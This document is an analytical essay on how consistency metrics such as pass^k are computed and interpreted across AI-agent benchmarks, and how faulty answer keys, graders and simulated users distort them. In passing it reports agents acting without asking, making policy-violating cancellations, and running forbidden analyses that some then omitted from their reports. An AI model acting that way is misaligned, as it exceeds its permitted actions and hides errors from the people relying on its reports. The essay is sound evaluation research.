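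A reproduced result is right or wrong, and so is a database after a refund. Much office work is harder to grade that way, because a report can contain most of what it should. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, give each run a score between 0 and 1 and then apply a threshold. Their benchmark has 300 tasks. In 161 of them the agent works mainly with simulated services such as email, calendars and customer records, 101 involve video, images or documents, and 38 are consultations with a simulated user who reveals important facts only when asked. The score is:

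score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Completion is the weighted share of the task's requirements that the agent met. Robustness is the share of failing tools from which it recovered, or 1 if no tool failed. Safety is normally 1, but a single forbidden action sets both it and the whole score to 0. In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list contains three people called Zhang. An agent that picks one without asking scores 0, and nine of the 14 models did this in all three runs.

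A run passes if its score is at least 0.75, and each task has three runs.

In the main experiments, Ye and colleagues switched off their simulated tool failures, so every run received the full 0.2 for robustness. This made the threshold of 0.75 more lenient than it looks, because a run could pass with a completion of about 69% (0.8 × 0.6875 + 0.2 = 0.75). An agent could leave out nearly a third of the requirements in all three runs and still count as reliable on the task, whereas a run on τ-bench fails if it misses one change to the database.

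A threshold also affects what counts as inconsistency. Suppose one agent scores 0.76 in all three runs of a task, and another scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.74. With a threshold of 0.75, the first passes the task and the second fails it, although the second has a higher average score. An agent whose scores vary slightly around 0.75 appears less consistent than one whose scores swing between 0.8 and 1, because only the first agent's scores cross the threshold.

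The following results cover the 199 tasks that do not involve images or video:

| Model | Average score | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.4% | 82.4% | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.4% | 82.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 78.4% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.3% | 82.9% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 67.5% | 69.3% | 40.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.3% | 68.8% | 37.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest average, but Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest pass^3. Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the same share of tasks at least once, but the share Gemini passed in every run was ten percentage points lower than Sonnet's.

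Ye and colleagues recalculated the pass^3 ranking with other thresholds and compared it with the original, using the Kendall correlation. This is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so it equals 1 when nothing changes:

| Threshold | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the ranking at 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

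At a threshold of 0.90, about one pair in eight swaps places. The ranking is reasonably stable for small changes, but the published order may not hold for a company that needs nearly complete work. The ranking also depends on the formula's weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If both were 0.5, a run without tool failures could pass with half the requirements met, and the correlation with the original ranking would drop to 0.78.

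Newer models improved more at passing a task at least once than at passing it every time. On the 161 service tasks, pass@3 rose from 80.8% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 91.3% with Opus 4.8, while pass^3 rose from 70.8% to 75.2%. GPT-5.6 sol scored 8.5 points higher than GPT-5.4 on pass@3 and 2.7 points higher on pass^3. Both newer models therefore had a larger share of tasks that they passed in some runs and failed in others.

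### Runs with different tool failures

In a separate Claw-Eval experiment, each call to a simulated service failed with a fixed probability. The service returned an error in 70% of these failures and responded several seconds late in the rest. Pass@3 hardly changed as the failure rate rose from 0 to 0.6, while pass^3 dropped by up to 24 points. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, with a pass^3 of 56.5% when the failure rate was 0.6.

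Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that failures reduce consistency more than capability. However, some of the drop occurred because each run had a different random set of failures, so an agent that behaved the same way every time could still pass one run and fail the next. The scoring also became stricter, because robustness was no longer automatically 1. An agent that recovered from only half of the failing tools needed a completion of 81% to reach the threshold, up from 69%. The experiment usefully measures how often an agent gets through three runs on an unreliable system, but the result mixes the agent's variation with the system's.

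### Knowing when to stop an analysis

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the steps an agent takes during a run, whereas the benchmarks so far mostly evaluate the outcome. Its 97 tasks imitate quality-control projects in industry, where an engineer has to check that one step is valid before moving on to the next. For example, a capability index compares the variation in a manufacturing process with the limits in its specification. The index means little if the process is unstable, so the engineer has to check stability first and take a different approach if the check fails.

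A data generator produces versions of the same project, some in which a check passes and some in which it fails. In 48 tasks the agent should continue to the end, in 18 it should switch to another analysis, and in 31 it should stop. The grader examines the agent's recorded steps, and the agent passes a task only if it takes the whole correct route. Running a forbidden calculation counts as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report.

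Each of 13 agents attempted every task three times. Pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37% and pass^3 from 10% to 29%. Peng and colleagues conclude that frequent mistakes go unnoticed in single runs, but most failures were on tasks that an agent failed in all three attempts. Even the agent with the highest pass@3 failed 63% of the tasks every time.

At matching points in the projects, agents chose correctly in 92% of cases when they should continue, but in only 19% when they should not. On the 18 tasks that called for another analysis, the 13 agents made 234 first attempts, and only six followed the correct route to the end. In 216 of the 234 attempts, the agent calculated capability indices for a process that its own data had shown to be unstable. Eleven of the 13 agents never got any of these tasks right three times in a row.

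Judging the agent's steps makes the test stricter than judging only its final report would. Quality-control experts reviewed a sample of reports from 11 of the agents, including 32 from runs in which the agent had made a mistake at a point where it should have stopped or changed its approach. Of these, 17 stated a forbidden conclusion or recommended an action based on one. The other 15 left out the invalid number or used an alternative that the experts accepted, so a company that relies only on the final report might count those runs as successes.

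A small change to the instructions can also affect where an agent fails. When Peng and colleagues told the agents that a justified stop would count as completing the task, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% in cases where it should not continue, but fell from 82% to 67% in cases where it should.

### Four versions of the same question

Rerunning a task doesn't change it, except for the wording of any simulated user. *Humanity's First Exam* also varies the question. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Cloud published this benchmark in November 2026. It has 544 simple questions in 136 families of four. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models answer in a single reply without tools, so the benchmark tests models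 rather than agents.

The benchmark's strictest measure is family pass^4, which requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly in every run. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly in single runs, but scored only 80.5% to 92.4% on family pass^4. If each question is run four times, a family requires 16 correct answers. A model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly would get all 16 right for 61% of families. The top models scored higher than that, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of all wrong answers to visual perception.

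A model can get a low family score because it hasn't learned to answer one kind of question or because its answers vary between runs. If a model always answers three questions in each family correctly and always gets the fourth wrong, its pass^1 and ordinary pass^4 are both 75%, but its family score is zero. Another model could get the same family score by making occasional mistakes on all four questions. Comparing ordinary pass^4 with family pass^4 helps distinguish the two causes.

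Kelly and colleagues also deliberately chose easy questions that are difficult for models. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. The benchmark is therefore good for comparing models on known weak spots, but its scores do not measure how often a model fails on simple questions in general.

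### Who reports pass^k

Some AI developers, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, now recommend pass^k or build tests around it. Competitions also use it. CAR-bench reports pass^1 for comparison but describes pass^3 as its measure of readiness for deployment.

Many published results on the same benchmarks, however, are still averages of single runs. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper about a training method, reports pass@1 on τ²-bench, averaged over the benchmark's three domains. That average cannot show whether training helped the model solve new tasks or made it more consistent on tasks it could already solve. Repeated runs revealed this distinction in Microsoft's training experiment.

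The voice part of τ³-bench also measures single-run success. *τ-Voice* uses 278 tasks to test agents that talk to customers by phone. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks by text, while the voice agents completed 31% to 51% on a clear line. Background noise and interruptions add variation between calls, so a measure of consistency would be especially useful. An agent that averages 51% could have a pass^4 anywhere from 7% to 51%. AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for agents that help maintain industrial equipment, has adopted pass^k but reports pass^1 by default.

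The pass^4 scores for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in τ-Banking come from Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, not from OpenAI. One advantage is that Sierra tested all the models in its May update under the same conditions. Developers who publish their own results rarely give the prompts, settings and computing budget, as Sierra points out in its *τ-Bench leaderboard* announcement. Entries on that leaderboard link to complete records of the runs, so anyone can calculate pass^k for an entry that includes several runs of each task, even if the developer advertised only an average.

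### Why the scores cannot be compared

The benchmarks use the same name for different measurements:

| Benchmark | k | Runs per task | Estimator | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (telecom) | 1 to 4 | 4 | Unbiased | The phone and account pass every test at the end |
| τ-Banking in τ³-bench | 1 to 4 | 4 | Unbiased | The final database is correct |
| Claw-Eval | 3 | 3 | Always-passed share | A score of at least 0.75 |
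| DMAIC-Bench | 3 | 3 | Always-passed share | The agent takes the whole correct route |
| CAR-bench | 3 | 3 | Always-passed share | The agent solves the task correctly |
| Humanity's First Exam | 4 | Repeated runs of four related questions | Share of families without an error | A correct answer |

Some of the differences would be easy to remove. Anyone with the results of four runs can calculate pass^3 as well as pass^4, and the always-passed share is a special case of the unbiased estimator. Even with the same k and estimator, though, the benchmarks would still have different pass rules. Claude Opus 4.6's 70.4% on Claw-Eval can count runs in which the work is about two thirds complete, while a single wrong turn fails a run on DMAIC-Bench, where the best agent scored 29%.

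The choice of tasks has an even larger effect. GPT-5.2 failed more than half of the τ-Banking tasks in every run, which limits its pass^4 however consistent it is on the rest. On Humanity's First Exam, the top five models answered at least one question correctly in every family, so nearly all of their lost points come from inconsistency across runs or versions. An agent with a pass^4 of 20% on one benchmark can therefore be more consistent than an agent with a pass^4 of 80% on another. The difference between pass@k and pass^k is a better guide to consistency, but it also depends on k and on how many tasks are near the limit of the agent's ability.

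Even within one row, two scores are comparable only if the settings and the benchmark version match. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 on Claw-Eval's service tasks was 32.3% with a low reasoning budget and 55.9% with a high one, while GPT-5.4's stayed between 57.8% and 61.5%. *MAD-OPD* used a release of τ²-bench with more than 75 corrections to the retail and airline tasks, so its scores in those domains are not directly comparable with those Barres and colleagues published in 2025.

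## How faulty tasks, graders and simulated users affect the score

Mistakes in a benchmark can make an agent fail a run in which it did nothing wrong. How much this lowers pass^k depends on whether a mistake causes failures in random runs or in every run of the same task.

### Random errors and fixed errors

Suppose a perfect agent takes a test whose grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct runs at random. Each run then passes with probability 0.98, so the chance that all eight of eight runs pass is 0.98⁸, or 85%. For twenty runs it is 67%. If the grader is reliable but the answer key is wrong for 2% of the tasks, the agent fails those tasks every time and passes the rest every time, so it scores 98% at every k.

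An ambiguous instruction has a different effect again. Suppose that on 4% of the tasks the simulated customer has two credit cards and is equally likely to name either, while the answer key accepts only one. The agent passes these tasks half the time:

| Flaw, with a perfect agent | pass^1 | pass^8 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader rejects 2% of correct runs at random | 98% | 85.1% | 66.8% |
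| Wrong answer key on 2% of tasks | 98% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Ambiguous payment method on 4% of tasks | 98% | 96.0% | 96.0% |

The score on a benchmark that runs each task once would fall by two points in all three cases. The random error lowers pass^k the most because it affects every task equally, and for a given average success rate, an even spread across tasks always gives the lowest pass^k.

If a grader rejects a share f of correct runs at random, it multiplies pass^k by (1 − f)^k, even for an imperfect agent. Wrong answer keys multiply pass^k by the share of tasks with correct keys, provided the agent would have done equally well on the other tasks if their keys had been correct. When pass^k is plotted on a logarithmic scale against k, random rejections make the curve steeper, while wrong answer keys lower the whole curve without changing its shape.

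An evaluator who knew f, the share of correct runs that the grader rejects, could correct the score for these rejections, but at large k this requires a very precise value of f. At k = 20, the evaluator would divide the score by 0.82 if f is 1% and by 0.54 if f is 3%.

A grader that wrongly accepts failed runs at random hardly changes pass^k, because a failing agent would have to be wrongly accepted in every run. It inflates pass@k instead. If the grader accepts 2% of failed runs, an agent that always fails would appear to solve a third of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts. A grader that misses the same mistake every time distorts pass^k more, because it raises the score at every k and extra runs do not expose the error.

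### A consistent grader can still be wrong

A company whose agent serves real customers has no answer key, so it often uses a language model to read the conversation and decide whether the agent succeeded. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared such a judge with the database check on 2,160 runs from τ²-bench's airline and retail domains. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded the same run twice, but it agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of the runs.

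Two people also labelled 120 of the runs and confirmed 11 in which the agent violated the policy by changing the database. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel, but the conversation ended politely and the judge passed the run. The judge passed at least 10 of the 11 runs, even when it was given the policy document or the full transcript. A stronger model used as the judge passed six. When given the policy document, the stronger model failed all 11, but it also failed most of the correct runs.

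A simple rule caught all 11 without a language model by comparing whether the task required a database change with whether one occurred. The rule relies on the benchmark's expected answer, so a company could not apply it to live requests.

If an agent made the same forbidden cancellation in every run, a judge like this one could give it a perfect pass^k. The database check would catch that error, but it would miss a policy violation that leaves the database in the correct final state. Im cites a study of τ²-bench's airline domain by Rabinovich and colleagues, in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data violated the policy even though the final database was correct.

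### The errors in τ-bench's airline tasks

The database check also depends on a correct answer key. Princeton lists known problems in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues later audited the tasks and found errors in 25. The answer key contradicted the policy in nine, the customer's instruction was ambiguous in eight, and eight had a database or grading error. One tool for upgrading a cabin changed the price but not the cabin. Other tasks involved reservations whose dates had already passed, or a date of birth that differed between the answer key and the database.

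Removing the 25 flawed tasks nearly doubled the average pass^5 of 13 agents, from 20.8% to 40.0%. Since the flawed tasks were half of the total, the agents' average pass^5 on them must have been 2 × 20.8 − 40.0, or 1.6%, almost as low as if the tasks had been impossible.

Agents could still pass the flawed τ-bench airline tasks in some runs. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists 13 agents' success rates on the 26 tasks without known problems, which range from 32.1% to 83.1% and average 62.0%. On the page for all 50 tasks, the rates range from 21.3% to 58.8% and average 44.4%. If both pages use the same runs, the agents passed about 25% of their runs on the 24 excluded tasks. The flaws therefore reduced pass^5 by a much larger proportion than they reduced the ordinary success rate.

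The cleaned scores may be somewhat too high. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that agents rarely passed, used two language models to judge whether failed runs deserved to fail, and then checked each task by hand. They instructed the models to stop if a run had passed. This procedure finds errors that lower the score but is unlikely to find an answer key that accepts bad work. It also examines hard tasks most closely, so the remaining tasks may be easier than average for reasons unrelated to the errors.

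### Agents marked wrong for correct work

Researchers at Amazon repaired τ-bench's tasks instead of removing them, and called the corrected version τ-Bench Verified. While developing a safeguard that asks the user to confirm before an agent changes any data, they found that errors in the original benchmark capped scores at roughly 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *SABER*). They also judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions left out necessary details.

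Some of the original answer keys penalised agents for following the policy. Under the airline's rules, a customer with a delayed flight can receive a compensation certificate only after changing or cancelling the reservation. In one task, the customer wanted to do neither, but the answer key included a $150 certificate. An agent that correctly withheld the certificate would fail every run. The answer key for a retail task involving Mei Davis's order included exchanging an item for an identical one, which the shop's policy forbids.

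Other answer keys accepted only one of several legitimate results. Two pairs of flights suited a customer who asked for the second-cheapest flight, but only one pair counted as correct. In a retail task, the agent had to record a reason for cancelling an order. The policy allowed both "ordered by mistake" and "no longer needed", but the key accepted only "no longer needed". An agent whose choice varied between runs would look unreliable even though it served the customer equally well each time.

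Several of the listed corrections should not normally affect the score, because τ-bench compares final databases. These corrections allow independent actions in a different order or remove an unnecessary calculation from the answer key. At least one correction is debatable. A customer says the airline has already approved a cancellation by phone, and in the original answer key, the agent looks up the reservation but does not cancel it. Cuadron and colleagues changed the key to require the cancellation, although a real customer could invent such an approval.

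They tested three models on both versions, without their safeguard, and averaged three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

In the airline domain, GPT-5 moved from last place to first after the corrections. The original gaps between models could be due to chance, since there are only 50 tasks, but GPT-5 gained 34 points and Qwen only nine. A model that follows the written policy closely may lose more points when the answer keys violate that policy. Kirgis and colleagues used this pattern to find suspicious tasks by looking for ones that more capable agents failed relatively more often. The SABER paper reports only average success, so it does not show how much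 the corrections changed pass^k.

Careful reviewers also disagree about which tasks are broken. Amazon's list of flawed tasks and the list by Kirgis and colleagues match on 41 of the 50 airline tasks. Both lists include 20 of the tasks, neither includes 21, and the other nine appear on only one list. Human reviewers agreed with 23 of the 35 tasks that GPT-5 flagged and 24 of the 33 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged. Anyone reporting a score on a "clean" version of τ-bench therefore needs to state whose version they used.

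Thinkingbox avoids part of this problem by excluding any task with more than one defensible final state. This makes grading more reliable, but it leaves out requests that a competent employee could reasonably resolve in different ways.

### How much the simulated user varies

τ-bench's simulated user writes every customer message, including the opening request, at temperature 1. The Thinkingbox user writes only the replies after a fixed opening request, at temperature 0.3 and under strict instructions. It must copy names, numbers and dates exactly, answer only what the agent has just asked, and reply "I don't know" if it has no answer.

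Li and colleagues examined 15,000 Thinkingbox conversations from 15 models, and in 5,843 of them (39%) the agent finished without any reply from the simulated user after the opening request. The true share is probably higher, because the sample included only cases in which at least one of the models had prompted a reply. In the runs without a reply, all the variation came from the agent.

An agent that handles new wordings badly would therefore be more likely to show that weakness on τ-bench. Thinkingbox comes closer to measuring only the agent's own inconsistency. Nobody appears to have run the same agents on the same tasks with both kinds of simulated user, so the size of the effect on pass^k is unknown.

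### When the simulated user makes things up

A simulated user can also invent an order number or contradict its instructions, and the agent may then take the wrong action because it reasonably relied on what the user said. Li and colleagues checked the 19,390 simulated-user replies in their sample for such errors. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 separately judged whether each reply contradicted the evidence or contained an unsupported claim that could affect the task. When the two disagreed, they exchanged arguments for up to five rounds.

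The judges flagged 1,227 replies (6.33%) as unsupported. Two people then reviewed 60 flagged and 60 unflagged replies without knowing which had been flagged. One confirmed 32 of the flagged replies and the other confirmed 30, while both agreed with the judges on all 60 unflagged replies. This suggests that about 3% of all replies were unsupported. The figure could be higher, because a sample of 60 can't rule out errors in a few percent of the unflagged replies.

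About 6% of the 15,000 conversations contained at least one flagged reply. If half of those conversations contained a real error and every such error caused a failure, a perfect agent would pass about 54% of the tasks in all 20 runs, assuming the errors were spread evenly across tasks. The real effect must be smaller, because an invented detail does not always change the outcome. Li and colleagues do not report whether runs with flagged replies failed more often.

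The error rate also varied widely between agents. The judges flagged 0.39% of the simulated user's replies to Qwen3.6-27B, 1.71% of those to Claude Opus 5 and 23.88% of those to GPT-5.2. The same model simulated the user each time, so the variation probably came from the agents' questions. When an agent asks for information the customer does not have, the simulated user has more opportunity to invent it. The human review was too small to confirm the rate for each agent.

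In τ-bench's retail tasks, Yao and colleagues traced only four of 40 failed runs to mistakes in the customer's instructions. That share may be too low, since Cuadron and colleagues later judged almost half of the retail instructions incomplete. In the airline tasks, Kirgis and colleagues found one simulated user that confused the direction of a flight and another that cancelled a booking when it was supposed to ask for a certificate.

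Yao and colleagues also argue that an imperfect simulated user is realistic, since real customers forget things and do not know company policy, and agents have to cope with them. This is a good reason to keep a simulated user who approves a bad suggestion without checking it. It is a weaker reason to keep one who changes the request, because a human employee would follow the new request, but the grader still compares the result with the original one.

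### Outages and timeouts

Thinkingbox counts technical faults as failures, but its software first retries a request up to five times after certain temporary server errors and allows ten minutes for each model response. In the audit, 63 of the 9,157 conversations with user replies (0.7%) still ended in a technical error. If errors occurred at that rate and were spread evenly over the tasks, an agent that made no mistakes would pass only 87% of the tasks in all 20 runs.

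The effect on the score also depends on how the errors are spread across tasks. Outages that spoil 100 of a model's 10,140 runs could remove as few as five tasks from the list of those it always passes, if they hit all 20 runs of each, or as many as 100, if each outage hits a different task. The ordinary success rate would fall by about one percentage point in either case.

Counting outages as failures makes sense when the score describes a complete service, because a customer whose request gets no answer does not care whether the model or the server was at fault. It makes less sense when comparing models, because an outage during one week of testing is weak evidence about a model that another company may run on different servers.

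Errors from the agent's tools are different because the agent can respond to them, for example by retrying a search, using another tool or telling the customer that the system is down. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures this ability separately by comparing accuracy with and without deliberately introduced faults. Timeouts are harder to attribute, since a slow server and an agent that keeps repeating the same steps can both exceed the time limit.

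Evaluators can deal with most of this by recording why each run ended and reporting the score with and without technical errors. If they replace spoiled runs, they should set the rule for doing so in advance and apply it regardless of the result. If they drop the runs, the unbiased estimator can use a different number of runs for each task. But it can't estimate pass^20 for a task with only 19 valid runs, so evaluators who plan to report pass^20 need a few spare runs.

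### How repeated runs reveal broken tasks

A task that many agents fail in every run is worth checking for faults, though a single failed run is weak evidence of one. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a 0% success rate over many runs as a sign of a possible fault in the task or grader before concluding that the model is incapable. Kirgis and colleagues started their search with tasks that had a combined success rate below 5% across all agents.

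A task that every tested model fails in all runs may simply be hard. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a set of 580 customer-service tasks with emotional users, a person used the agent's tools to complete a selection of these tasks, which proved that they could be solved. An earlier manual review of every task in the benchmark found 101 that needed correction before release.

Failed runs can help identify the flaw. If different agents keep reaching the same final database state and it differs from the answer key, the key may be wrong. If the final state depends on which credit card the customer happened to name, the instruction is ambiguous. An agent that ends in a different wrong state each time is more likely to be making its own mistakes.

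Reviewing only the tasks that an agent often fails can miss faulty tasks that it passes. When building τ-bench, Yao and colleagues looked for faulty retail tasks among those that gpt-4-turbo rarely passed, but the Amazon team later found wrong answer keys in retail too. The builders could produce an answer key by copying and editing the agent's actions. If the agent had broken a rule and nobody noticed, the key would contain the same violation, and the agent could pass the task repeatedly. To find such a task, someone must also check successful runs against the policy.

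## Whether pass^k measures reliability in real use

Even on a benchmark without errors, pass^k only measures how reliably an agent completes fixed tasks in a simulator. A company that wants to use the agent needs to know how it will handle real requests.

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. Pass^k is similar, with k runs in place of the period. But the engineering definition also needs an operational profile, which lists the demands a system will face and how often each occurs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, points out that no such profile exists for an agent that can receive any instruction in plain language.

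### The argument for the metric

The case for pass^k as a measure of reliability in use rests on five premises:

1. A deployed agent receives the same request many times.
2. Repeated runs of a benchmark task resemble those requests.
3. The runs are independent.
4. One failure is costly enough to outweigh the successes around it.
5. Nobody checks the agent's work or lets it try again.

Wattamwar and colleagues give a shorter, common version of the argument. They reason that agents in production must work on the first attempt without supervision, so pass^k is the appropriate metric. But pass^1 already measures success on the first attempt. The lack of supervision is a reason to reject pass@k, but it does not explain why an agent should have to succeed k times. Milletarì and Kundu similarly observe that users want a task solved without having to ask again, but they conclude that pass^1 is a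 central measure of practical performance.

The premise that requests repeat is only partly true. A shop may receive thousands of refund requests, but each comes from a different customer with a different order. Scheduled work, such as compiling the same report every Monday, comes closer to exact repetition, although the data still change each week.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) therefore applies pass^k to ten different instances of each task type on ServiceNow, a platform for running company workflows. With Claude Opus 4.6, an agent that worked through a command line succeeded 78.7% of the time but handled all ten instances for only 40.6% of the task types. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it handled all ten for 9.1%. These scores reflect what a company experiences better than scores from ten runs of one instance would. They also combine chance failures with failures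 on instances that are harder than the others.

Benchmark runs are easy to make independent because each one starts afresh, but real requests share servers and software. Suppose an otherwise perfect agent fails every request on 2% of days because of outages. With 100 requests a day, it averages two failures a day, the same as an agent that fails 2% of requests at random. But the agent with outages has a 98% chance of a day without failures, while the other has a 13% chance. Shared causes of failure can therefore greatly change the chance of a perfect record even when the average number of failures stays the same.

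### A hundred customers with different requests

The strongest objection to pass^k is that it doesn't predict how many customers an agent will fail when they bring different requests. Suppose 100 customers each bring a request drawn at random from the same mix as a benchmark's tasks. The agent's chance of handling any one of them is its average success probability over that mix, which is pass^1. An agent with a pass^1 of 58% will fail about 42 of the 100 customers, whatever its pass^k for larger k.

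GPT-6 Astra passed every run on more than three times as many Thinkingbox tasks as Kimi-K3, but their average success rates were 58% and 57%. At those rates, they would fail about 42 and 43 out of 100 customers who each make one request. If the requests are independent random draws, the number of failures would have a standard deviation of about five for both agents.

If eight customers each bring a randomly chosen task, the chance that an agent serves all of them successfully is (pass^1)^8, or 1.3% for an agent with an average success rate of 58%. Agarwal and colleagues interpret pass^8 as the chance of eight good experiences in a row, which is correct only if all eight customers bring the same task.

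Consistency can be a disadvantage when customers can ask again. If an agent has a 58% chance of completing any task, it would serve about 58 of 100 customers on the first attempt and about 24 of the remaining 42 on a second, for a total of 82. An agent that always completes 58% of the tasks and always fails the rest would still have served only 58 after the second attempt. This comparison assumes that the first failure did no lasting harm.

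### How much work a company can hand over

Defenders of pass^k can reply that a company does not have to give the agent every request. Suppose it gives 58 of the 100 requests to one of the same two agents and the other 42 to its staff. With the all-or-nothing agent, the company can choose the 58 requests that the agent always completes and have no failures. With the uniform agent, about 24 will fail whichever 58 it chooses. Pass^1 is the same for both agents, but only the all-or-nothing agent can handle some of the requests unchecked.

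Pass^k at large k helps estimate how large that part is. But the company benefits only if it can recognise the dependable tasks before the agent starts. If a tenth of the 58 requests it gives to the all-or-nothing agent are ones the agent always fails, the agent will fail about six customers.

An agent's past results predict its later results well when the tasks are exactly the same. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent on 128 tasks, four times each in one session and four times each in another. The number of successes per task had a correlation of 0.92 between the two sessions. Over all eight runs, the agent never solved 83 tasks, always solved ten and sometimes solved the other 35. The many tasks it never solved account for part of the high correlation.

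A new customer's request is harder to classify. In Thinkingbox, a car-insurance customer asked for more time to pay but was not entitled to it. Another customer could send the same message and be entitled to an extension. An agent might always handle one case correctly and always fail the other, and a company that sorts requests by their opening message could not tell the two cases apart.

### Ability and consistency

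Pass^k mixes ability with consistency. An agent that fails every task in every run is perfectly consistent, but its pass^k is zero. This is not much of a problem for a company deciding what to delegate, since it cannot hand over a task that the agent never completes. But a developer trying to improve the agent needs to distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of consistency.

Whether a low pass^k comes mainly from inconsistency or inability depends on the benchmark. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 19 models five times on 467 tasks that require long sequences of dependent calls to software services. Pass@5 ranged only from 85.4% to 92.3%, so every model completed most tasks at least once. Pass^5 ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%, and most of that spread must come from differences in consistency. On τ-Banking, by contrast, GPT-5.2's low pass^4 came mainly from tasks it never passed.

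Rabanser and colleagues propose a separate measure called outcome consistency. For a task with an observed success rate p, it is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

Multiplying out the square gives 1 − 4p(1 − p). Since the average of p(1 − p) is the difference between the first two points of the pass^k curve, an agent's true outcome consistency is

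1 − 4 × (pass^1 − pass^2)

An agent with a 60% chance of passing each task has an outcome consistency of 0.04, while one that always passes 60% of the tasks and always fails the rest has an outcome consistency of 1. The measure can be calculated from pass^1 and pass^2 alone, but it puts consistency on a separate scale.

With few runs, the observed score is too high on average. An agent that passes every task half the time has a true score of 0, but over five runs it would average 0.20, because runs rarely split evenly between passes and failures, and five runs cannot. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

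This formula was wrong in the first version of the paper. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, it gave any task with mixed outcomes a score of zero, so it measured only the share of tasks with the same outcome in every run. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* apparently still uses the old formula, since all its scores correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 26.

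Those scores show that consistency and pass^k can rank agents in opposite orders. One agent had the same outcome in all five runs on 18 of the 26 tasks, but it averaged only 32.1%, and its pass^5 cannot exceed that average. Another had the same outcome every time on only 13 tasks but averaged 78.5%, or 102 successes in 130 runs. It could reach that total only by passing at least ten tasks in all five runs, so its pass^5 was at least 38%.

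### Whether reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy

The Princeton researchers published their first results in February 2026 and later extended them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They tested agents on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors and on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark in which an assistant browses the web, reads files and runs code. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

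Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics in the study. Others measure whether an agent follows similar steps each time, how well it copes with rewording and tool faults, how well it judges its own success, and how serious its rule violations are. An overall reliability score averages the results for consistency, robustness and predictability. The study reports safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

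Accuracy, meaning the average success rate, rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more from run to run.

The comparison between accuracy and reliability depends partly on their scales. In Princeton's tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability had less room to rise, since even the least robust agent scored 0.84 on the robustness component. The two can also be compared by how far they fall short of a perfect score. From the least to the most reliable agent, the failure rate falls from 83.3% to 25.4%, a factor of 3.3, and the shortfall in reliability falls from 0.31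 to 0.13, a factor of 2.4. Accuracy still improves more by this measure, but the difference is much smaller.

Outcome consistency also partly depends on accuracy. An agent with 16.7% average accuracy cannot score below 0.44 on consistency, because it must fail most tasks most of the time, whereas an agent with 50% average accuracy can score as low as 0. This may partly explain why the least accurate agent in the tracker scored 0.80 while one with 50.3% accuracy scored 0.55.

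The four most accurate agents in the tracker also had the four highest scores for outcome consistency, from 0.81 to 0.87. With five runs per task, a score of 0.85 means that two runs of the same task would have different outcomes about 9% of the time, compared with 28% for a score of 0.55.

In *New Paper*, a post about the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt that forecast because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the previous one.

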